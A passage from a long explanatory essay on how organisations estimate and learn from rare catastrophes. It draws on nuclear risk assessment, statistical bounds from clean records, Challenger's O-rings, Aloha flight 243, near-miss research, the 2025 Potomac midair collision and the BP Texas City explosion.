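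Their own advice is to remove hazards through design. A factory can replace a dangerous chemical with a harmless one, or use connectors that only fit together the right way. A shipbuilder can install lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink. None of this requires exceptional crews, though somebody has to recognise the hazard first.

### Results in hospitals

Hospitals have adopted high reliability methods more eagerly than almost any other kind of organisation. Roberts (2018) warned that the methods had spread so fast that a gap had opened between practice and research. Despite this enthusiasm, evidence on results is limited, and most of it compares a hospital with its own earlier performance.

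One of the better-known results comes from Cincinnati Children's Hospital, where managers trained staff to prevent errors, changed how errors were investigated, and publicised the lessons. In 2012 Stephen Muething and colleagues reported that serious safety events, meaning lapses in care that caused significant harm, had fallen from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days (adjusted for outpatients). The average gap between events rose from 19 days to 55. The fall is large, but the researchers had no comparison hospital, so they could not rule out other causes. The hospital also changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them helped. At the original rate, staff had about 19 serious events a year to learn from, far more than an organisation preparing for a rare catastrophe would have.

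## Whether the chance of a rare catastrophe can be estimated

Meltdowns are too rare for anyone to check a nuclear power station's safety by counting them, as a hospital can do with serious events. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps, valves and generators, parts that break down often enough to measure. If this works, a missing record matters much less than the learning explanation suggests, because an agency could calculate the chance of an accident it had never experienced.

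### How engineers build the number

Engineers set out the calculation as a fault tree. They put the disaster at the top and work backwards, asking what would have to fail for it to happen and what would cause each of those failures, until they reach parts with known failure rates. They add the chances where any one of several faults would be enough (a good approximation when the chances are small) and multiply them where several faults must occur at once.

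Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years and then depends on two backup pumps, either of which can cool it. Each pump fails to start 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, and the reactor loses its cooling about once in 100,000 years. Engineers can calculate this rate from records of power cuts and pump tests, without observing the reactor for 100,000 years.

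In 1966, General Electric said its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year, because each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years (Raju, 2014, *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*).

A much larger attempt followed. Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who proposed using computers and operating data to add up the probabilities of countless chains of failures. The Commission promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it. Its officials wanted to show that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over as regulator.

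The Reactor Safety Study, published in 1975, gave very low probabilities for serious nuclear reactor accidents. A review led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and complained that the summary's "soothing tones" hid how uncertain the probabilities were. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

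The weakest step is usually multiplying the failure probabilities, because this assumes that the backups fail independently. Suppose that one power cut in 1,000 comes with a flood that disables both pumps in the earlier example. The reactor would then lose its cooling about once in 9,000 years instead of once in 100,000, and nearly all the danger would come from the flood. Engineers call a single fault that disables several backups at once a common-cause failure.

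The 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of Fukushima's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju supposes that each generator has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in any year. If they failed independently, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

Engineers include the common-cause failures they can think of. But once they have fixed the obvious routes to an accident, much of the remaining risk may come from routes that nobody has put on the tree. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) identifies a subtler bias towards optimism. Analysts often assume that the chance of trouble leading to core damage is about the same as the chance that the protective equipment happens to be out of action. This estimate can be far too low if, for example, the storm that cuts the power also floods the generators.

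### The calculations against the record

Raju counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012. He included two partial meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France, one of which involved only 50 kilograms of fuel, and counted the three reactors at Fukushima separately. Rose and Sweeting (2016) also used past core melts and estimated a rate about half as high. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of nuclear accidents, so they had to use data from the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool.

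| Source of the figure | Reactor-years per core-damage accident |
|---|---|
| Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam, India (operator's claim) | 10 million |
| Westinghouse's AP1000 (maker's calculation) | 2.0 million |
| Areva's EPR (maker's calculation) | 1.4 million |
| US regulator's goal for calculated risk | 10,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting, from past accidents | 3,704 |
| Raju, from past accidents | 1,906 |

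The two estimates from past accidents differ by a factor of two, mostly because of differences in what was counted. The makers' figures differ from both by a factor of hundreds or thousands. If Areva's rate had applied to every reactor in Raju's count, the expected number of accidents would have been about 0.01.

Given the record, Raju calculated a chance of less than one in a billion that the true rate was as low as the makers claimed. He allowed for reactors becoming safer over time, but by a factor of 50 at most, which is too small to be fair to the makers. The EPR and the AP1000 were new designs that had not yet entered service, and Areva claimed a rate about 740 times lower than the one Raju observed. Anyone who rules out an improvement of more than fiftyfold has nearly rejected that claim before looking at the data. Raju's count shows that the older reactors melted down far more often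 than once in a million years. The new designs might be better, but almost all the evidence for that is the makers' own calculation.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports risk analysts' defence that many assessments cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant, and so should not be compared with an accident record that includes a tsunami. This is reasonable for those assessments, but Areva and Westinghouse had included outside hazards such as earthquakes and floods in theirs. Officials have also used the numbers in public without this restriction. A former head of India's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance of a nuclear accident there at "1-in-infinity".

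Others object that the industry modifies its reactors after each accident, so the record describes reactors that have since changed. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers' customers also learn from accidents, yet insurers find stable patterns in their losses. The evidence on learning is mixed. Rose and Sweeting found that it had little or no effect on the rate of core melts, though with so few melts a real effect would be easy to miss. Wheatley and colleagues used a broader set of accidents, those costing at least $20 million, and found that the rate per reactor had fallen since the 1970s and dropped markedly after Chernobyl.

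Raju thinks the industry privately distrusts its own figures, because suppliers have tried so hard to avoid liability for accidents. If a meltdown costing $200 billion happened once in 1.4 million reactor-years, the expected cost would be about $140,000 a year per reactor, which a power company could easily afford. But the suppliers' reluctance is weaker evidence than Raju suggests, because, as Knight saw, a company facing a single ruinous loss cannot count on averages. It might refuse the liability even if it believed the odds.

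Predictions may also understate the chance of failure outside nuclear power. Helm's *Managing Extraordinary Risks* cites work by two engineers who found that structures fail thousands of times more often than predicted.

### What a clean record can prove

An agency that has recorded no disasters can still calculate how high the risk could plausibly be. If each of n independent trials has a chance p of failure, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a value close to 3/n (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded). This is the 95% upper bound. If the true risk were any higher, the chance of a clean record would have been less than 5%.

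*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, reports that it takes 29 clean trials to bound the failure rate below 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100, and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. By the same calculation, the gas depot's ten quiet years rule out only a yearly risk above about 26%, while the real risk was 1 in 200.

The bound is only an upper limit on the risk, so a short record without failures doesn't suggest that the risk is large. But showing that the risk is tiny takes a very long record. Designers of flight-control systems have long worked to targets of around one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To show by testing alone that one computer meets this target, they would have to run it for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

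NASA's Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for ways around this. Their target was ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A single computer that just met it would run for an average of more than 1.1 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but fault-tolerant computers are expensive and few projects can test even ten.

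Another approach is to fix bugs as they appear and project the improvement forward. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% after programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Reactors have the same problem. To confirm Areva's figure from experience, operators would need about 4.2 million reactor-years without an accident. A fleet of 400 EPRs would take more than 10,000 years to accumulate that much operating time.

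Even these calculations hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A pilot learns little about crosswinds from a thousand landings in calm weather. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor cannot rule out that the tests repeat one another, a run of successes may do little to raise her confidence. A few early failures can sometimes help, because they show that not all the tests were repeats.

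### Losses without a stable average

The cost of a catastrophe can be as hard to estimate as its frequency, because a single event can make up most of the losses. Wheatley and colleagues collected 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014, valuing each death at $6 million, and Fukushima alone accounted for almost 60% of the total cost. Adding it to the losses recorded before the tsunami would have multiplied the total by about two and a half. The average height of 174 people, by contrast, would hardly change if one of them were the tallest person in the world.

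Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. Wheatley and colleagues describe the larger accidents since 1980 with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (x/u)^(−α), where u is the smallest loss considered. With their estimate of α, about 0.55, an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. Rarer accidents therefore add more to the long-run cost than common ones, and accidents in each tenfold range of losses add nearly three times as much as those in the range below.

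When α is less than 1, the average loss keeps rising without limit as the record grows longer, because sooner or later an accident costs more than all the earlier ones combined. Real losses must have some maximum, but nobody knows what it is, and the expected cost depends heavily on it. Wheatley and colleagues put that cost at around $1.5 billion a year worldwide if Fukushima was about as bad as an accident can be, and at about $5.5 billion if the worst case is ten times larger.

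They also found that after Three Mile Island the typical accident became smaller while the tail of the distribution became heavier. The median loss fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. Better reporting of small accidents could explain part of that fall. But the overall pattern is what one would expect if the industry learned mainly from common accidents, because operators had many moderate accidents to study and hardly any enormous ones.

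The largest accidents may not follow the same curve. When the researchers ranked accidents by radiation released, four of them (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 Kyshtym disaster in the Soviet Union) formed a cluster well above the trend. They call such outliers "dragon-kings" and suspect that past a certain point an accident runs out of control. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reaches the same conclusion. However, the first analysis rests on 15 radiation releases, and the evidence from dollar losses is weaker. If the largest accidents do follow a different curve, even an excellent record of ordinary accidents would be a poor guide to the worst ones.

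The forecasts also changed quickly. In 2015 the three researchers gave a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. Their next paper, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), describes a larger set of 216 events. Its abstract, reprinted by the Rising Powers Initiative, gives a 50% chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. A regulator could use either figure to justify preparing for another Fukushima, but an insurer would charge very different premiums depending on which figure it used.

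### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation can be carefully done and still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out what this means for very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument in a safety report is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument holds. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The second term of the formula is then one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. If the report's figure were 1 in 10, the same correction would barely change it.

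More than one argument in a thousand may be flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get between 1 and 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The explosion was 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

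Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up in New York State, physicists estimated that the chance of it converting the Earth into an exotic form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk they were calculating.

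The argument did have a flaw, and the collider had run for five years before anyone corrected it. The argument relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies despite natural collisions of the same kind. But observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous the universe is, because a destroyed planet has no observers left. This is the most extreme form of the problem of the quiet record. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom allowed for it in 2005 and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion a year, so the danger still appears to have been negligible.

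That outcome points to the weakness in the formula. The result depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and nobody has a good way to estimate that chance. If it is one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. The chance can be very low, since a mistake in a proof that dropping a pencil is safe would not make pencils dangerous. Ord and colleagues accept that this term is the hardest to estimate, but they think that whoever proposes the experiment should have to argue for a low value.

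They applied this to the Large Hadron Collider, the larger machine near Geneva. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from it, and the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. To stay within that limit, the chance that the machine destroys the Earth if the argument is flawed must be below about 0.15%. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who assessed the risk, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A figure that small applies only if the theory is right, so it doesn't help estimate the chance that the theory is wrong.

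Independent arguments do help. Mangano and a colleague made three about the black holes a collider might create. First, the black holes would evaporate. Second, any that lasted would probably keep their electric charge, in which case they could be dangerous only if those made naturally by cosmic rays were dangerous too. Third, dangerous ones would already have consumed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail together. Engineers rely on backup pumps for the same reason, but one mistake common to all the pumps could make them fail together, and the same is true of the arguments.

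Ord and colleagues also applied the formula to their own reasoning. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the 10% chance that they are right raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands lost an eighteen-foot section of its roof at 24,000 feet. First-class passengers were left strapped into their seats in the open air. The pilots managed to land, but a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, had been swept out and 65 people were injured.

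Downer uses this flight as his main example of an epistemic accident, in which a well-founded engineering belief turns out to be false. Boeing had divided the aluminium skin into panels about ten inches square, with straps around them to stop cracks from spreading. If the skin tore, a panel was supposed to flap open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches. Engineers knew that tiny cracks could form around the rivets, but expected inspectors to find them well before they reached that length.

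Boeing had tested these beliefs. Its engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin flapped open as planned. They also pressurised and depressurised a half-section 150,000 times, twice as many as they expected in an aircraft's working life, and found no major cracks.

But the test section was new, well made and kept in a dry laboratory, so its clean record over 150,000 cycles did not show how an old, corroded aircraft would hold up. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and had spent its life in warm, salty air. In places the glue between its aluminium sheets had not bonded properly, so salt water seeped in, corroded the metal and strained the rivets. Small cracks formed along a row of rivets and joined up almost at once into a tear much longer than 40 inches.

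Downer argues that no amount of diligence could have removed this kind of error. Engineers have to simplify the world to test anything, and they choose what to leave out using theories that may be wrong. A fault tree has the same limitation, because the analyst draws it from what engineers believe about the parts.

The Aloha case is less clear-cut than Downer suggests. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised the airline's maintenance, and engineers already knew that early 737s had bonding faults that led to cracks. Hopkins, who tells companies to look for obvious precursors, could fairly count these cracks as one. Downer replies that inspectors had no reason to see the cracks as deadly, and that the airline received few if any penalties. Both can be right, because better maintenance might well have saved the aircraft without anyone discovering that the theory was wrong.

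Downer expects epistemic accidents, which result from engineers' false beliefs, to recur until engineers find the false belief, and he expects engineers to learn from them. In 1954, for example, two de Havilland Comets broke up within four months because their square windows concentrated stress at the corners. Investigators recovered the wreckage after the second crash, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

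He attributes the safety of modern airliners to decades of repeating this process. They are much safer than tests and models alone could establish. Manufacturers changed their designs slowly. They were reluctant to replace aluminium with composites, for example, because they could no longer have relied on what they had learned about aluminium. Their aircraft also flew so often that hidden errors came to light, though this took many crashes. A head of the US aviation regulator told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process".

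In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer concludes that other industries cannot copy this. Nuclear operators have far fewer reactors of any one design, and the public would not tolerate decades of meltdowns while operators learned from them. He therefore thinks people should doubt claims that reactors are similarly safe. This is a serious problem for the learning explanation's hope that organisations can learn to prevent catastrophes, because the industry that best supports this hope learned from its own catastrophes.

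Composites are an awkward case for his argument. Boeing's 787, whose body is mostly carbon fibre, has carried passengers since 2011 without a structural failure like Aloha's. But the oldest 787s are only about 15 years old, younger than the Aloha aircraft was when its roof came off.

### What rough estimates are good for

Such calculations can still identify important sources of risk when their totals are unreliable, as they were in Rasmussen's study. Two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a small loss of coolant, and the operators' actions made it worse. The study had named both as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

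The NRC's historian thinks risk assessment became more useful once officials stopped trying to use it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies. By 1982 the agency was using it to set priorities for research and inspections. An engineer can correctly rank the risks from two valves in the same plant even if both estimates are too low by a factor of ten, as long as the errors are similar. Such comparisons are less reliable when the analysis leaves out one of the dangers.

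Refusing to estimate the chance of a catastrophe is not neutral. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that experts' rough and disputed probabilities are often the only ones available, and that when a decision cannot be avoided, doing nothing is itself a choice.

The collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore shows that a rough estimate can be useful. On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and struck one of the bridge's piers. The bridge fell, killing six men who had been repairing the road. A year later the National Transportation Safety Board announced that the bridge's owner could have calculated the risk beforehand, using a method that the association of American state highway officials published in 1991.

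The method multiplies the number of ships passing each year by the chance that a ship goes off course, the chance that a stray ship hits the bridge, and the chance that the collision makes the bridge collapse. The NTSB found that the risk was almost 30 times the accepted limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for an important bridge, or nearly 3 in 1,000 a year. That is about the same as the Army engineers' estimate for a disastrous flood in New Orleans. The Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the bridge, had not done this calculation, which the rules required only for newer bridges.

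Investigators later traced the ship's loss of power to a loose wire. Nobody could have predicted the wire, but the risk to the bridge could still be estimated, because ships lose power or drift off course often enough to count. The estimate did not have to be precise, either. If the NTSB's figure were five times too high, the bridge's risk would still have been almost six times the limit. The method suits dangers made up of familiar events, and would have been much less help with the Aloha fuselage.

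### Acting without a number

Sometimes even a rough estimate is little more than a guess. Officials then need some other basis for deciding.

One approach is to plan for the worst case. In its strict form, this means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely that outcome is. Engineers follow a milder version when they build in a large safety margin, like the one that saved the containment building at Three Mile Island.

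To apply the rule, somebody has to decide what the worst case is. The river district could plan for the highest flood on record, or one a metre higher, or a flood on the night of an earthquake, and the rule gives it no reason to stop there. If it imagines a bad enough disaster, every option ends in ruin and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. If it stops too soon, it may prepare thoroughly for the wrong disaster, as Britain did with influenza.

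Another approach is precaution. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This principle is useful against an industry that demands proof of harm before it will change anything. But officials still need a rough estimate of how likely the harm is to judge whether a measure is cost-effective.

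Stricter versions, which would forbid an activity until someone shows it to be safe, avoid that problem, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that they forbid every course of action, because every option carries risks. For example, a country that closes its nuclear reactors as a precaution may burn more coal. Officials can also tie precautions to something they can observe, as AI developers do with capability thresholds, but they still have to decide where to set the threshold.

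The remaining approach is to prepare for trouble in general. Helm, who worked in the New Zealand prime minister's department, argues that major disasters are usually too rare for probabilities to much influence the plans of businesses and governments. He recommends dealing with known hazards where worth the cost, and otherwise building what he calls generic resilience: early detection, spare resources, and people with the authority to improvise. A government that cannot foresee each disaster can still spread the cost of these preparations over all of them.

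Helm admits that resilience has no agreed definition and is hard to measure before a shock. An agency can therefore claim to be resilient as easily as the oil companies in Alaska claimed to be ready for a large spill. General preparation can also be a poor substitute for a specific measure. The search for large asteroids was cheap and it worked, although Helm doubts that guarding against very rare threats such as meteorites is usually worthwhile.

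In the early and mid-1990s, engineers, businesses and local officials in Christchurch studied how natural hazards could damage the city's essential services, and published the results in 1997. The report led to many upgrades. When major earthquakes struck, starting 13 years later, critical services either escaped damage or were restored quickly. The engineers could examine the city's pipes, cables and bridges and find the ones most likely to break, even though they could not have known when the earthquakes would come.

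## Whether near misses can replace the missing disasters

An organisation with no disasters to study may still have plenty of near misses. If people can learn from these, the lack of a disaster record matters much less. High reliability researchers are hopeful that they can. Weick and his colleagues praise crews who treat every small fault as a chance to learn. Researchers who study how people learn from results are more doubtful, because a near miss ends well, and anyone who judges decisions by their outcomes may take it as evidence that the precautions work.

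### Damaged seals on the space shuttle

Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes the best-known example of people growing used to a warning sign. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, a primary and a backup, and the designers had meant to keep hot gas away from both. But for years engineers had been finding damaged rings on boosters recovered from earlier flights.

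Vaughan found that they went through the same steps each time. They noticed the damage, formally acknowledged it as a risk, analysed it, formally accepted it, and flew the shuttle again. Each safe return gave them a precedent for the next review.

- **November 1981.** After the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring. Rings with deeper cuts still sealed in tests, so they judged the damage acceptable.
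- **Early 1984.** Erosion appeared in two joints on one flight. Engineers now regarded some erosion as normal, provided it stayed within the limit they had worked out.
- **January 1985.** On the coldest launch so far, gas blew past the primary rings in two joints. Engineers accepted this too, partly because the backups had held.
- **April 1985.** A primary ring never sealed at all, and gas damaged the backup behind it. Engineers blamed a fault that their leak test had missed, and made the test stricter. NASA imposed a formal restriction on launches because of the problem, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

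Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers followed NASA's review procedures carefully, and through those procedures they gradually came to treat a departure from the design as expected. She did not think they were reckless or broke rules. She put less weight on schedule pressure and poor communication by managers than the presidential commission that investigated the disaster did.

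The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of that commission, objected to the engineers' reasoning about safety margins. A ring had eroded by a third of its radius, and tests suggested it would fail only if the erosion were three times as deep, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. The erosion showed that nobody fully understood the joint, so nobody could be sure the next ring would erode by only a third.

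The night before the launch, forecasters expected temperatures below freezing. Engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting because cold rubber seals more slowly. NASA managers challenged the evidence, since gas had also leaked on a warm day. The company's managers then withdrew the advice.

The engineers had better evidence than they realised. They looked mostly at flights with damage, which had occurred in both cold and warm weather. The commission pointed out that they should also have looked at flights without damage. On the 23 earlier flights with usable records, rings in the main booster joints were damaged on all four flights with joints colder than 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the nineteen warmer flights.

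### What people conclude when nothing happens

In the Challenger case, it is hard to separate the effect of safe returns from the effects of schedules, budgets and rank, but experiments can do this. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. Some participants read that the manager's decisions had led to success, some that they had led to failure, and some that only luck had prevented failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both quite differently from the one who failed.

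In a second set of studies, participants operated a simulated planetary rover and decided each day what it should do, using estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. Everyone received the same failure data, but the group that also read about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often. According to Dillon and Tinsley, people who learn of near misses feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, giving managers a more accurate probability might not change what they do.

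*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examined how people interpret near misses in scenarios such as a household facing a hurricane and an oil rig threatened by a storm. People underestimated the danger and took more risk when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that had not occurred, but were more willing to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that had almost happened.

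Good wording may not be enough to turn a near miss into a useful warning. Peter Sandman (2014), a risk communication consultant, reads this research as showing that saying "it almost happened" only cancels the reassurance people take from a near miss. People who hear that version take about as many precautions as people who have heard of no near miss.

Sandman also argues that feeling reassured by near misses can be rational. A safety professional may know from other plants that, say, one in fifty tanks that nearly explode later explodes. For her, more near misses mean more danger. A worker who does not know that ratio has to estimate it, and hundreds of near misses without an explosion are evidence that it is low. Both can reason correctly from the same report and reach opposite conclusions. The report will work as a warning only if the professional first convinces the worker that she knows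 the ratio.

### The case for reporting systems

Aviation provides the best argument for collecting near misses. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

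In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System with NASA. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) describes how it works. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can voluntarily report mistakes and hazards. NASA runs the system so that the FAA does not learn who made the reports, and the FAA may not use them to punish anyone. Experts read each report and warn the people concerned if the danger is urgent, then remove identifying details and add the report to a public database.

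These arrangements give people less reason to hide a mistake and let every airline learn from another's near miss. Airlines later added their own reporting programmes and began to pool data through ASIAS, a programme that had 42 participants in 2012 and more than 250 in 2024.

From February 2009 until January 2025, no American airline had a crash that killed large numbers of people. Reporting near misses probably contributed to that record, but so did better equipment, training and aircraft design, and nobody can rerun those sixteen years without the reports to measure how much they helped.

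### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

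The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a charted route that passed beneath the approach to one of the airport's runways. A helicopter flying over the eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach. On the night of the accident, the controller relied on the helicopter's crew to see the jet and avoid it. The crew said twice that they had it in sight, but they probably never identified the right aircraft. They were also flying too high, and the collision happened at about 278 feet.

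There had been many near misses. The table shows the main records that the NTSB found of close encounters between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport. Some of the reports may describe the same event.

| Record | Period | Close encounters | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 | The airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 | The FAA's air traffic organisation and ASIAS |
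| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 | The FAA's air traffic organisation and ASIAS |
| Reports to NASA's system | 1988 to 2024 | 33 | The public |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 | The Army |
| Radar data (within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically) | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 | The FAA's air traffic organisation and ASIAS |

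Radar recorded about 13 encounters a day, while airline pilots reported about 18 a year. Many of the radar encounters were probably harmless, because a mile is a comfortable distance if both pilots can see each other. But the FAA had not been using its radar data to track how often aircraft came close. Price (2026) told the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that close encounters had no standard definition, and that early estimates of their number conflicted with later ones.

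One automated FAA system flagged 874 potentially dangerous events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed them, mostly to check whether anyone had broken the rules, and classified none as a near midair collision.

Another measure made the airport look safer than average, but it could not show how often helicopters and jets came close near the runway. It counted how often equipment on airliners instructed pilots to climb or descend because another aircraft was too close. Crews near the airport received 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. The equipment gives none below 900 feet during a descent, because it would produce too many false alarms there.

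The helicopter operators knew even less than the FAA. The Army did not take part in ASIAS or analyse its helicopters' flight data for safety. In 13 months of radar data, about half the helicopter flights on this stretch of Route 4 exceeded its height limit at least once. Helicopter crews often did not know they had set off an alarm in an airliner. When investigators told one operator about its part in these events, it changed its procedures.

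Yet controllers at the airport had recognised the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, they formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway approach. One member recalled hearing that this was impossible for reasons of security or continuity of government. In 2022 the group asked the FAA to mark three places on the helicopter chart as having a high risk of collision, including the site of the 2025 collision. The FAA refused because its rules allowed such "hotspots" only for movements on the ground. It was also supposed to review the route every year, but could not show investigators that it had. Six weeks after the collision, it removed that stretch of Route 4 from the chart.

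Psychology alone cannot explain this, because the controllers had read the 2013 event as a disaster that almost happened and had proposed a remedy, which they lacked the authority to carry out. Their managers had a reason to leave things alone, since the airport could handle more traffic when pilots kept their distance from other aircraft by sight. One operations manager described the habit of "making it work", and the NTSB thought that reliance on pilots' eyesight had gradually become normal, much as damaged seals had at NASA.

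Hindsight is less of a problem here than with Turner's inquiry reports, because the controllers had marked only three places on a map.

### What a count of near misses can show

By itself, the count of 15,214 close encounters gives no information about the risk of a collision. The expected number of collisions a year is the number of encounters a year (about 4,680) multiplied by the chance that an encounter ends in a collision. With no collisions in 15,214 encounters, the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of about 1 in 5,070 on that chance. Multiplying the two gives at most 0.92 collisions a year. Someone with no radar, who knew only that 3.25 years had passed without a collision, would get the same answer by dividing 3 by 3.25.

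Counts at different distances are more useful. Another FAA system recorded an average of 65.6 encounters a month within 1,000 feet on Routes 1 and 4, and 5.6 a month within 500 feet. Halving the distance cut the number almost twelvefold. If that pattern continued down to 50 feet, roughly the distance at which aircraft of this size collide, there would be a collision about every 50 years. If each halving below 500 feet cut the number only fourfold, as it would for aircraft passing one another at random, there would be a collision about every year and a half.

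The calculation is crude, and the gap between the two answers shows how much they depend on the assumed pattern. But even one collision every 50 years is a high rate for a short stretch of river beside one airport. The FAA could have made such an estimate before the accident from data it already had.

### Whether small incidents share causes with catastrophes

The calculation assumes that a collision is a more extreme version of a close encounter. Many safety programmes rest on the broader assumption that fewer minor accidents will mean fewer disasters. This goes back to H. W. Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, who estimated in 1931 that for every accident causing a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Later safety managers drew this ratio as a pyramid and based the assumption on it.

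That follows only if the minor accidents and the disasters have the same causes. Suppose a refinery has 100 injuries a year, 96 from slips, falls and strained backs and four from chemical leaks. If better boots and handrails halve the first group, total injuries fall to 52. The managers can report a great improvement, but an explosion is as likely as before.

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid while a faulty gauge gave a false reading. The liquid overflowed into a tank called a blowdown drum and shot out of its open stack, and the vapour exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured. In its 2007 report, the US Chemical Safety Board criticised BP for relying on the refinery's low injury rate as a measure of safety. That rate mostly reflected everyday accidents and gave a false picture of the danger from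 the equipment.

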